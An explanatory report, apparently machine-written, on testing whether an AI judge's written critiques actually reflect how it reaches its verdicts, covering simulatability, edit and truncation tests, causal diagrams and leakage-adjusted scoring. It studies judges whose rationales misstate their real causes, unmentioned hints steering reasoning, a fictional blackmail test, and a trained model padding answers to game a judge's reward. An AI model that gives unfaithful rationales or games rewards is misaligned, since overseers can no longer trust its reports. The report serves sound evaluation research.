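# Testing an AI judge's written reasons by whether they predict its verdict

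## Judges, their written reasons, and two ways of testing them

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually the answers that other language models give to users. Developers use judges because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge can score hundreds of thousands of answers for a benchmark, pick out the better answers for a training set, or supply the reward signal for training another model. A judge in that last role is called a generative reward model. Most judges produce a verdict, which is a score or a choice between answers, and a rationale, which justifies the verdict in prose. Many papers call the rationale a critique.

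People read rationales to learn why an answer did badly, and automated systems act on them too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, had another model rewrite answers, with instructions to change only what the judge's critiques called for. Anyone who uses a rationale this way assumes it is related to how the judge reached its verdict. Researchers have tested that assumption by asking someone else to predict the verdict from the rationale, and by altering the rationale to see whether the verdict changes.

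### What a judge produces

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and names the better answer. Wang and colleagues give an example that asks what caused the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, social inequality, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of the American war. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to the weakness of Louis XVI. The judge writes that both answers are factually correct, but that A is better structured because it sets out several connected factors, and is therefore the better choice.

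When the judge sees a single answer, it gives a score, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls pointwise scoring. A typical prompt, from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), instructs the judge to weigh helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, write a short explanation, and then give a whole number from 1 to 9. For an answer on how vaccines work, the judge might write that the part on antibodies is right but that the answer leaves out immune memory, and then give a 6. Some developers split the score into separate criteria. In the reference set-up in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the judge considers one criterion at a time and replies True or False. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights.

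Some AI judges write their rationale before the verdict and others write it after. A language model writes from left to right, each word conditional on the words already there, so a rationale that follows the verdict cannot have influenced it. Developers sometimes prefer that order anyway. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes a judge that agreed better with human annotators when it gave the score first, which also cut the text needed per judgment from about 150 tokens (word fragments) to 10. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model check whether each critique supported its verdict, and in seven of eight settings the two agreed more often when the critique came second. A good fit between rationale and verdict is therefore weak evidence that the rationale influenced the verdict, since the fit was usually better when it could not have done so.

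### Correct verdicts with flawed critiques

The usual check on a judge is to compare its verdicts with people's. For a pairwise judge this test is lenient, since random guessing would get half of them right. Wang and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with a poor critique, using the validation set of HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which human annotators recorded both a preference and their reasons. Among the verdicts that matched the human preference, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a model built for judging. The paper's introduction gives a range of 20–30%, which is lower than two of these three figures. In the French Revolution case, one of their examples, the judge chose the right answer but declared both answers correct, whereas the human annotator's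 complaint was that B gets the history wrong.

When the same researchers looked at models solving mathematics problems, they almost never found a right answer with invalid working. They attribute this to the number of possible answers, since a guess is much more likely to be right in a pairwise comparison, which has two, than in a mathematics problem, which has a great many.

The reliability of the percentages depends on how the researchers scored the critiques. Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how similar each judge's critique was to the human one. To test this method, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether a critique was correct, it agreed with the hand labels 73% of the time. When it extracted the arguments from both texts and measured their overlap, it agreed 80% to 94% of the time, depending on the formula. Some of the 26% may therefore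 be scoring error. The method also counts a critique as flawed if it relies on a sound reason that no annotator wrote down.

Other ways of comparing a judge's reasons with reference reasons give the same general picture but quite different rates. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split human rationales into separate points and matched each with at most one of the judge's reasons. The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the points, and o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 despite similar accuracy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reference rationales that Gemini 3 Pro had compiled from the human judgments. They found misaligned rationales in 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, less than half the figure above.

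It seems well established that correct verdicts often come with poor reasons, though nobody can say precisely how often. But a poor reason may still be the judge's actual reason. The judge in the French Revolution example may well have chosen A for its structure. If so, its critique is poor as history but accurately reports why it chose A. A critique could also match every point the annotators made even though something else decided the verdict.

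### Plausible and faithful explanations

Research on explaining machine-learning models distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took up this distinction from earlier work and argued for keeping it strict. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was right. Jacovi and Goldberg were concerned that a court might read a model's prediction of reoffending next to a convincing explanation and mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning.

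Jacovi and Goldberg drew two rules for measuring faithfulness. The measurement should not use human ratings of an explanation's quality, because people cannot see the model's reasoning, and if they could they would not need the explanation. It should not use human reference answers either, because a method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a reference answer brings in people's ideas of what the model ought to have done. By the second rule, the comparisons with human critiques in HelpSteer3 are useful but do not measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg's example of an explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness is text from a generator trained on human-written explanations, and a judge trained to write critiques like an annotator's is in much the same position.

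They also asked researchers to stop treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. A further complication for judges is that "faithful" covers two different properties.

Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises. Answer A explains in two sentences that yeast ferments sugars in the flour and that the dough traps the carbon dioxide. Answer B says the same thing over five paragraphs. Both are correct. The judge prefers B because it is longer, and would stop preferring it if someone trimmed it to A's length. In its critique, the judge writes, "Answer B gives the more accurate account of fermentation." The bias is realistic enough. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that ten of twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did, though longer answers also differed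 in content.

The critique is plausible because B's chemistry is correct. But it fails on *accuracy about causes*, the term this report uses for whether the factors a critique names are the ones that influenced the judge. The critique cites factual accuracy, when the judge was influenced by length.

*Dependence on the text* is a separate property, which holds if the verdict would have differed had the written rationale differed. The example doesn't settle whether it holds. Suppose the judge writes its critique first. B's length might lead it to praise B, and the verdict might then follow from that praise, so that if an experimenter swapped in praise of A, the judge would choose A. The verdict would then depend on a text that misreports the original cause, B's length. Or the judge might choose B whatever the critique said, in which case the rationale would have neither dependence nor accuracy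 about causes. If a judge gave its verdict first and then wrote "B, because it is longer", the rationale would be accurate about causes, but the verdict would not depend on it.

The literature often runs the two together. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, a study of judges, are concerned with rationales that persuade people while citing features that did not cause the decision, which is a failure of accuracy about causes. Their review of earlier work puts experiments on hidden cues that an explanation leaves out under the same heading as experiments that make a model answer early. Their formal definition pulls the two properties apart further than they may have intended. Write $r$ for the judge's ranking, $e$ for its explanation and $X$ for the features of the texts that count as evidence. The explanation is faithful, on this definition, if

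$$\Pr(r \mid X, e) = \Pr(r \mid X),$$

that is, if the explanation tells us nothing more about the ranking once the evidence is fixed. Now take a judge that works out its verdict on the page and reasons a little differently on each run. Its ranking varies with what it wrote, so it breaks the condition, even if every rationale is a truthful record of that run. An experimenter looking for dependence on the text would count the same behaviour as a success. Tapwal and colleagues regard the condition as hard to check directly and test something narrower, whether irrelevant labels on the texts shift the ranking or the explanation.

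### The two families of test

In one family of tests, a reader, either a person or a second model, sees the rationale and predicts the verdict. These tests are based on simulatability, which is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) applied the word only to models small enough for a person to step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) described experiments that use simulatability to test explanations. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is true. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

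Three tests of judges are based on this. In the *rationale-only test*, the reader sees only the critique of the two bread answers, not the question or the answers, and names the verdict it implies. That is easy if the critique ends with "so B is better", a problem known as leakage. In the *transfer test*, which is close to forward simulation, a second model gets the question, both answers and the critique, and the experimenter checks whether it also picks B.

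In the *new-case test*, the reader uses the bread critique to predict the judge's choice on a related pair, such as a long answer with a mistake and a short correct one. The literature calls this counterfactual simulatability, though the task has changed since 2017, and the experimenter now supplies the changed input while the reader predicts the output. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), nobody had previously measured counterfactual simulatability for machine-learning models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied it to the written explanations of question-answering models. Annotators decided whether an explanation logically implied an answer to a new question, and the score was the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), also on question answering, the predictor guesses once without the explanation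 and once with it, so that the difference can be attributed to the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg point out that treating forward simulation as evidence of faithfulness assumes that two systems give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way. The bread example contradicts that assumption, because a reader can pick B for its accuracy and agree perfectly with a judge that picked B for its length.

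The other family of tests keeps the same judge and changes what it has written, which requires a rationale that comes before the verdict. In the *truncation test*, the experimenter cuts off the critique at some point, perhaps after the first sentence or before it begins, and the judge must give its verdict from what remains. In the *edit test*, the experimenter changes the content, for instance by making the critique call B the less accurate answer, and the judge continues from there. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges became less consistent when instructed to give the verdict without explaining first. This suggests that writing a rationale matters, but the edit test is needed to find out whether its content does.

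Both of these tests concern dependence on the text. An experimenter must change an answer's length to test directly whether length affected the verdict. A *planted-cue test* does this. For example, the experimenter pads answer A with sentences that add nothing, then records whether the verdict changes and whether the critique mentions length.

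## What each test could show in principle

Suppose three judges each compare the same 100 pairs of answers to questions like the one about bread dough. Both answers in a pair are correct, but one is about twice as long as the other. All three judges pick the longer answer in the same 90 pairs and the shorter one in the other 10, and they always write that the answer they chose is more accurate. They write the same critiques and differ only in how they reach their verdicts.

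### Three causal structures

Let $X$ be the input, meaning the question and both answers, $R$ the rationale and $V$ the verdict. An arrow means "influences".

- The *text-led* judge follows $X \to R \to V$. The lengths of the answers influence what it writes, and it then decides entirely from what it has written.
- The *verdict-first* judge follows $X \to V \to R$. It prints its choice and then writes a critique to fit.
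- The *hidden-decision* judge settles on an answer internally before it writes anything. Call that decision $H$. Then $X \to H$, and $H$ produces both the critique ($H \to R$) and the verdict ($H \to V$). The critique comes first on the page, so the output looks just like the text-led judge's.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, drew similar diagrams for models that answer questions, with the written working in place of the rationale. They call the text-led pattern a causal chain. They call the hidden-decision pattern common cause, because the prompt influences both the working and the answer, but the working does not influence the answer. They suggest that a model in this second pattern is explaining an answer it already has. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same diagrams to newer reasoning models.

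The structure can vary from task to task within one model. When Bao and colleagues corrupted the numbers in GPT-3.5-Turbo's working on mathematical word problems, its accuracy fell from 74% to 2%. On long addition, the same change lowered accuracy only from 78% to 76%, but suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt lowered it to 23%. These results come from a 2023 model doing arithmetic, but they are a reason not to assume that a judge tested on factual answers would behave the same way on, say, poems.

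### What a reader can detect

A rationale-only test estimates how often each verdict goes with a given kind of rationale:

$$P(V \mid R) = \frac{P(R, V)}{P(R)}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on whether the critique or the verdict came first, or on whether either influenced the other. All three judges pick B exactly when their critique favours B. If the reader misreads five vague critiques from each judge, it predicts 95 of that judge's 100 verdicts correctly. A better reader might predict all 100, but it still could not tell the judges apart.

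*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) nevertheless lists this as a causal test, on the grounds that an independent model could not reproduce the original decision from a decorative explanation. The hidden-decision judge is a counterexample. Its critiques are decorative, in that deleting them would change no verdict, but the reader still scores 95. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) give a real example in *Thought Branches*. They had the model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. When its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the answer was no 99% of the time. But they describe the sentence's causal effect as minuscule, since the text before it had already determined the answer.

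A low score would be more informative than a high one. If a competent reader often predicted the wrong verdict from the critiques, it would be hard to argue that the judge was basing its verdicts on them, at least as their words are ordinarily understood. Bao and colleagues note that a disconnect between text and answer is hard to spot until the two contradict each other.

The transfer test gives the second model $X$ as well as $R$. Suppose this model agrees with the judge on 70 pairs without the critique and on 96 with it. The gain of 26 shows that the critique influences the second model. The gain is the same for all three judges because the second model receives identical material each time. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) diagrams three causal influences on a reader's success, which are the input, the meaning of the explanation, and whether the explanation reveals the output.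 None of the three is the explanation's influence on the model that wrote it.

### New cases have to separate length from accuracy

In the new-case test, a reader who has seen the bread critique expects the judge to choose the more accurate answer next time.

Suppose that in 100 new pairs the longer answer is also the more accurate one. The judges pick the longer answer 90 times, and the reader is right 90 times. A judge that went by accuracy could produce the same result, so the test does not detect the length bias. Now suppose the experimenter adds a factual error to every longer answer and leaves the shorter ones correct. The reader predicts the shorter answer, but the judges still pick the longer one 90 times, so the reader is right only 10 times. The reader would still be right about 90 times if the judge went by accuracy.

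Ordinary data contains both pairs in which the longer answer is more accurate and pairs in which it is less accurate. If there are 80 of the first kind and 20 of the second, the reader predicts $80 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.1 = 74$ of the 100 verdicts correctly. That is well above chance, so an experimenter might conclude that the judge's reasons explain its verdicts fairly well, even though accuracy has no effect on them.

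The answers in each new pair also need to differ enough in length. Mikhailov and colleagues found that, in verdicts on overall quality, judges chose the longer answer no more often than people did when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long, judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did.

Another gap is that the score in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* leaves out cases where the explanation implies no answer. The bread critique implies nothing about two equally accurate answers of different lengths, so the score would leave out those pairs, where a length bias would be easiest to see.

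All three judges respond to length in the same way, so they get the same scores on new cases. The test gives evidence about whether the stated reason is accurate, regardless of how the judge reached its verdict.

### What changing the text adds

An edit test that replaces the rationale with a text $r'$ estimates

$$P(V \mid \mathrm{do}(R = r')),$$

where "do" marks a value that the experimenter has imposed, as opposed to one that the judge happened to produce. To measure the size of the effect on a given pair, code the verdict as 1 for B and 0 for A and keep the answers fixed. The effect is then, in the form that Bao and colleagues use,

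$$E(V \mid X, \mathrm{do}(R = r')) - E(V \mid X).$$

Let $r'$ favour whichever answer the judge originally rejected. The text-led judge follows its new text and changes all 100 verdicts. The hidden-decision judge changes none, because $H$ depends on the answers, which are the same. The verdict-first judge prints its verdict before the text, so editing the text cannot change the verdict. The edit test therefore distinguishes the text-led judge from the other two. It cannot distinguish those two from each other, but the order of their output can.

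*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, counts only the cases where $r'$ takes the opposite side, because an unchanged answer is otherwise ambiguous.

The truncation test gives the judge an empty or shortened rationale. When the rationale is empty, the text-led judge has to guess, and about half its guesses match its earlier verdicts by chance. About 50 of its verdicts therefore change, while the other two judges change none. This difference is half as large as in the edit test, and the few dozen unchanged verdicts could mislead someone who forgot that the judge was guessing.

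### The direct path from the answers to the verdict

Real judges are unlikely to be as pure as these. A judge that writes its critique first still has both answers in its input when it gives the verdict. *Unveiling and Causalizing CoT* (2025) writes out the probabilities for a model that reasons before it answers. In the letters used here, they are

$$P(R, V \mid X) = P(R \mid X)\, P(V \mid R, X).$$

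The last factor contains both $R$ and $X$. The judge is text-led if $X$ makes no difference there, and has a hidden decision if $R$ makes no difference. If both make a difference, the answers influence the verdict both through the text and directly, which Bao and colleagues call full connection.

Instructing a judge to rely on its written reasons may not block the direct path from the input to the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes on two summaries, locked the notes, and told the judges to score from them alone. This should make the verdict depend more on the notes, but the prompt still included both summaries. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) also found evidence of such paths inside judges. In *Opening LLM Judges*, they intervened on the internal activations of 41 judges and located pathways that carry length and position biases.

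The direct path is one reason why an edit may leave a verdict unchanged even though the text normally matters. Imagine a judge that chooses B in the bread example as long as *either* the lengths or the critique favours B. Let $x$ and $r$ be the original answers and critique, $x'$ the same answers with A padded and B trimmed, and $r'$ a critique that favours A. Then

$$V(x, r) = V(x', r) = V(x, r') = \text{B}, \qquad V(x', r') = \text{A}.$$

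Changing the critique alone does nothing, and neither does changing the answers alone. When both change, the verdict changes.

Causal mediation analysis divides an effect between such routes. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes it as splitting the total effect into a direct part and an indirect part that goes through a mediator, here the critique. But for this judge, both parts are zero when measured separately, even though the total is not. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which concerns the actions of AI agents, defines the mediated effect as the total minus the direct effect. That definition would attribute the whole effect to the critique, while an edit test would attribute none of it to the critique.

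Such backup routes may be common. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that the same internal features had similar effects on a model's answers with and without written reasoning, and suggests that the model can use them by either route.

The edited text can also distort the result. A language model's only randomness is in the choice of each word, so a decision made before the first word of the critique must be a function of $X$. A critique favouring A would therefore have the same effect on the verdict whether the judge or the experimenter wrote it, provided the wording was the same. But a judge that prefers B rarely writes such a critique, so the experimenter has to supply one, and it may be quite unlike anything the judge would write.

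Macar and colleagues found that the effect of inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning depends on where the sentence comes from. They tested models deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences written by hand or taken from other contexts had effects near zero, while sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects. They also found that models often restate an idea after an experimenter has removed it. If a fair edit to a judge's reasons leaves its verdict unchanged, the verdict therefore does not depend on the text alone, but the text may still affect it.

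The table collects the expected results for the 100 pairs, with a final column for judges that use both routes.

| Test, and what the experimenter counts | Text-led | Verdict-first | Hidden-decision | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale-only: reader names the verdict | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Transfer: second model reaches the verdict | 96 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| New-case, longer answer more accurate: reader predicts the verdict | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
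| New-case, longer answer less accurate: reader predicts the verdict | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Truncation: verdict changes without the rationale | about 50 | 0 (already printed) | 0 | 0 to about 50 |
| Edit: verdict changes when the rationale favours the other answer | 100 | 0 (already printed) | 0 | 0 to 100 |

### A verdict can depend on a text that misstates its causes

The text-led judge gets the highest possible score on the edit test because its verdict depends completely on the text of its critique. But its critiques are wrong about the causes of its choices, since they attribute those choices to accuracy when they began with length.

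The edit test could not have revealed the length bias. Imposing $r'$ cuts the arrow from $X$ to $R$, so the experimenter learns nothing about what shaped the original rationale. In the factorisation above, the length bias is in $P(R \mid X)$, but the test examines only $P(V \mid R, X)$.

Macar and colleagues observed something very similar in a model answering multiple-choice questions. They added a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and selected 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each piece into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The sentences carried the hint's influence without mentioning it, since the model gave the hinted answer more often as more of them were moved. The rise was usually gradual.

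Their job-candidate experiment is closer to judging, since the model reads a document and returns a yes or no. Each résumé stayed the same except for the name, which suggested either a Black woman or a White man. They estimate, using a regression rather than edits to the text, that the sentences in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the resulting difference in decisions. The mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

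Not everyone would call such texts unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also found that unmentioned hints can act through the written reasoning, and argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. That seems fair when the reasons it does give influenced the verdict. The argument is less persuasive for the bread critique, which omits length and also attributes the choice to accuracy, which did not influence it.

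Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, recommend measuring the two properties separately, which they call "causal" and "explanatory" faithfulness. They add that a model might use words differently from people. A judge's verdict could then depend on its critique even if a person reading the critique in its ordinary sense would learn nothing about the real factors behind the verdict.

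Even if a critique mentions a feature, that feature may not have affected the verdict. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) notes that judges sometimes mention an answer's citations and still declare a tie.

### When prediction is enough

One could object that an overseer only needs to know what a judge will do, so if the rationales make its verdicts predictable, the causal relationship between the two has little practical importance. Some existing measures also focus on prediction. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) scores models' explanations of their own behaviour by how much they improve an observer's predictions compared with a baseline without them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) measures how useful explanations are to people by using simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's behaviour.

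The objection is right for some purposes. Suppose a company wants to know which support answers its judge will reject next month, and next month's answers will resemble this month's. A new-case score of 74 on a representative sample meets that need, whether or not the judge is text-led. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses naturally occurring cases, which suit this purpose. They also preserve any correlation between length and accuracy in the data.

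That correlation may not hold if the judge is used to train another model. The judge rewards length, so the trained model can raise its reward by padding its answers, including the bad ones. If the share of pairs in which the longer answer is less accurate rises from 20% to 50%, the reader's score falls from 74 to 50, which is chance level, even though the judge has not changed.

Prediction is also not enough for someone who wants to act on the rationale. Suppose the critique says B is more accurate, but the judge preferred B for another reason. A developer who improves the chemistry in answer A will find that the judge still prefers B. The developer needs a rationale that correctly identifies what caused the verdict, which new cases can test if they separate the possible causes. A reviewer who corrects a mistaken critique and expects the verdict to change accordingly is relying on the verdict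 to depend on the critique's text, and so needs an edit test.

The objection gives the least support to the rationale-only test, because an overseer who has the rationale normally has the verdict too and gains nothing from being able to guess it. The test does check whether the rationale and the verdict agree.

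## How a reader's success is scored

Accuracy, the most obvious score for a reader, is the share of the judge's verdicts that it predicts correctly. A reader may predict 86 of 100 verdicts correctly with very little help from the judge's reasons, because there are several other ways to get a prediction right.

Researchers developed the main corrections between 2020 and 2024, mostly for models that answered common-sense questions or classified pairs of sentences. Many of these models were versions of T5, a Google language model whose base version has 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The results are weak evidence about today's judges, but the same scoring methods can be used on them and have the same problems.

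### What inflates accuracy

A reader who tosses a coin correctly predicts about half the verdicts in a pairwise comparison. Guessing can do better when the judge gives one verdict more often than the other. If a judge chooses whichever answer comes first in 70 of 100 pairs, a reader can score 70% by always saying "first". Guessing can also do well when the verdicts are scores from 1 to 9. If a judge gives 60% of answers a 7, a reader who always says "7" is right 60% of the time.

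A capable reader can also judge the case without the critique. When one answer contains an obvious mistake, the judge and the reader will probably both reject it, whatever the critique says. If the critique gives away the verdict, the reader can predict it without considering the reasons.

### Comparing the reader with and without the rationale

To separate these influences, the experimenter has the reader predict the same verdicts under different conditions.

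| Condition | What the reader sees | What its accuracy reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Case only | The question and the answers | Chance, verdict frequencies and the reader's own judgment |
| Rationale only | The critique | Chance, verdict frequencies and how clearly the critique implies a verdict |
| Both | The question, the answers and the critique | All of these together |

The gain from the rationale is the reader's accuracy with the case and the rationale minus the accuracy with the case alone. It can be negative, since a critique can lead a reader to abandon a correct prediction. It also depends on how much room there is to improve. A more recent score, normalized simulatability gain, accounts for this.

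The gain is measured against the case-only baseline, so a baseline that is too low inflates it. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, the reader was a T5 model trained on the outputs of the model it had to predict, so it could learn which outputs were common. A reader working from a prompt alone may miss a judge's tendency to favour the first answer. Its baseline will then be too low, and the gain attributed to the critique will include information that a count of past verdicts would have supplied.

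Training the reader can also weaken the baseline. The same researchers found that a reader trained on inputs and explanations together relied so heavily on the explanations that, when given only the input, it did worse than a model trained on inputs alone. They fixed this by randomly hiding either the input or the explanation during training.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) compared the rationale-only condition with one that also included the input, using explanations written by people. On five-option common-sense questions, readers were right 69% of the time from the explanation and the options, and 81% when they also had the question. One question asks what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and its options include "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The explanation, "Usually a hamburger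 with friends indicates a good time", is much easier to use with the question. For sentence pairs, where the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, the figures were 98% and 99%. The researchers think the difference was so small because the annotators were told to write self-contained explanations. A judge's rationale-only score could likewise depend on whether its prompt asks for a critique that stands on its own.

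Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human reference answers means that a reader's prediction should count as correct when it matches the judge's actual verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead scored their readers against the right answer to each question, because some of their experiments added so much noise that the model's own answers became unusable.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

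Subtracting the case-only accuracy does not correct for leakage. If every critique consisted only of "A is better" or "B is better", the gain would be as large as possible. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) is meant to control for this.

The reader first tries to predict each verdict from the rationale alone. If it succeeds, the item counts as leaking. The experimenter then computes the gain from adding the rationale to the case, separately for the leaking and non-leaking items, and averages the two gains. Write $\mathbb{1}[v_i \mid r_i]$ for an indicator that equals 1 if the reader correctly predicts verdict $v_i$ from rationale $r_i$, and 0 otherwise. With $x_i$ for the case, $k_i = \mathbb{1}[v_i \mid r_i]$ for leakage, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ for the numbers of non-leaking and leaking items,

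$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}\Big(\mathbb{1}[v_i\mid x_i,r_i]-\mathbb{1}[v_i\mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \frac{\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1}{2}.$$

Here is an invented example with 100 items, of which 80 leak.

| Group | Items | Correct from the case only | Correct from case and rationale | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 48 (60%) | 76 (95%) | 35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 |
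| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 86 (86%) | 26 |

The critiques raised the reader's score by 35 points on items where they gave the verdict away and lowered it by 10 points on items where they didn't. The raw gain is 26 points because most items are of the first kind. The adjusted gain gives the two groups equal weight so that the larger one does not dominate, which makes it $(35 - 10)/2 = 12.5$ points.

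The adjustment can reverse a comparison. On common-sense questions, *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* reports that readers given the question and the explanation predicted one T5 model's answers 92% of the time and people's answers 90% of the time. After the adjustment, the LAS scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the human ones.

Equal weighting limits the influence of leakage but doesn't remove it. For a leaking item, the reader could already get the verdict from the rationale, so the gain in that group largely measures how often the reader was wrong without it. In the example, that gain was 35 points out of a possible 40, and it still counts for half of the final score. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, say it is unclear how taking the average solves the problem.

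Pairwise verdicts make the grouping less reliable. Suppose 60 of the 100 critiques reveal the verdict and the other 40 contain no clue to it. The reader guesses on those 40 and gets about 20 right, which the metric counts as leaking. The split is the same 80 to 20, though only 60 critiques leak. The original experiments had three possible outputs per item, so lucky guesses would have been less common. The researchers also tried replacing the yes-or-no grouping with finer levels of leakage, based on the reader's calibrated probabilities, and their scores typically changed by less than a point.

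The scores were more sensitive to the choice of reader. With the sentence-pair data, human explanations scored 4.3 when the reader was T5 and −1.1 when it was another model, RoBERTa-Large, although the margins of error were wide. Three of the researchers also took the reader's role on 600 items. They could name the output from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking. The item-level scores from people and from T5 had a rank correlation of only 0.29.

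### One test's success is another's leakage

The leakage indicator $k_i$ records the result of the rationale-only test for each item. In the invented example, the judge would score 80% on that test, which an experimenter might report as a good result. LAS treats the gain on those same 80 items as suspect.

Both treatments are reasonable because they answer different questions. Counting the 80 as successes makes sense for checking whether the critiques support their verdicts. This matters when software rewrites answers according to the critiques, since a critique that argues for A next to a verdict for B would lead the software to make the wrong changes. The 20 failures are then the items to inspect. If the question is whether the critiques tell a reader anything beyond the verdict, the 80 are suspect, because a judge that wrote only "B is better" would score 100.

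The same disagreement exists in research on question answering, where some systems are designed to require a property that LAS controls for. In the systems Wiegreffe and colleagues discuss, one model writes an explanation and a second model answers from that explanation alone. The explanation must therefore be enough to determine the answer, a property the researchers call sufficiency.

The leakage indicator covers more than plain statements of the verdict. A reader can name the verdict from either "B is better" or "A calls yeast a mineral, while B correctly explains fermentation," so both count as leaking, even though the second is what a useful critique should look like. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* acknowledges that leakage does not make an explanation bad. It estimates that explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% on sentence pairs.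 Crowdworkers' ratings of the explanations were also more closely related to whether a reader could recover the output from the explanation alone than to the LAS score.

### When nearly every critique leaks

If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty ($n_0 = 0$) and LAS is undefined. Pruthi and colleagues raised this objection and added that the score can be misleadingly high when all but one of the explanations leak.

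The adjusted score becomes unstable when almost all critiques leak. Suppose 99 of 100 leak and the reader gains 40 points on them. The adjusted score is then 70 if the rationale for the remaining item corrects the reader's prediction, 20 if it leaves the prediction as it was, and −30 if it makes a correct prediction wrong.

Judges may well be in this position. Their prompts usually ask for a critique that leads to a verdict, so a judge typically states in its critique which answer is better.

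Later experiments confirmed the problem on other tasks. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, deliberately produced bad explanations by giving the explanation generator only the label, without the sentences or images. LAS scored these slightly higher than explanations generated from the full input (0.068 against 0.047). Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested several metrics on yes-or-no questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. When every explanation contained a sentence like "The answer is True", LAS returned no score. It also scored explanations that merely restated the question and answer as a statement higher than relevant facts supplied by people.

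### Masking the verdict

One reply is to mask the words that give the verdict away. The experimenter deletes or blanks out phrases such as "A is better", along with any scores and closing recommendations, and has the reader predict the verdict from the rest of the critique. The difference between a judge's masked and unmasked rationale-only scores estimates how much of the reader's success came from stated preferences.

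It is hard to decide how much of a critique to mask, because the same words often express both the reason and the preference. For example, removing "so B is better" from "Answer B gives the more accurate account of fermentation, so B is better" leaves a comparison that still favours B. Removing "more accurate" as well leaves "Answer B gives the account of fermentation", which favours neither answer but no longer contains a reason. A low score after heavy masking may therefore mean only that the experimenter removed the reasons, and a high score after light masking may mean that some leakage remains.

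Jiang and colleagues argue that simple masking does not work for explanations in prose, where leaking and informative content are usually entangled. Their metric, RORA, is a more elaborate version of the same idea:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. The researchers then identify the words it relies on. They chose a small model because it should pick up shortcuts but not follow reasoning.
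2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that the same question appears with several versions of its explanation.
3. A reader trains on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using the words that change between them.
4. The score is the improvement in the log-probability that this reader gives the correct answer, compared with a reader that has no explanation.

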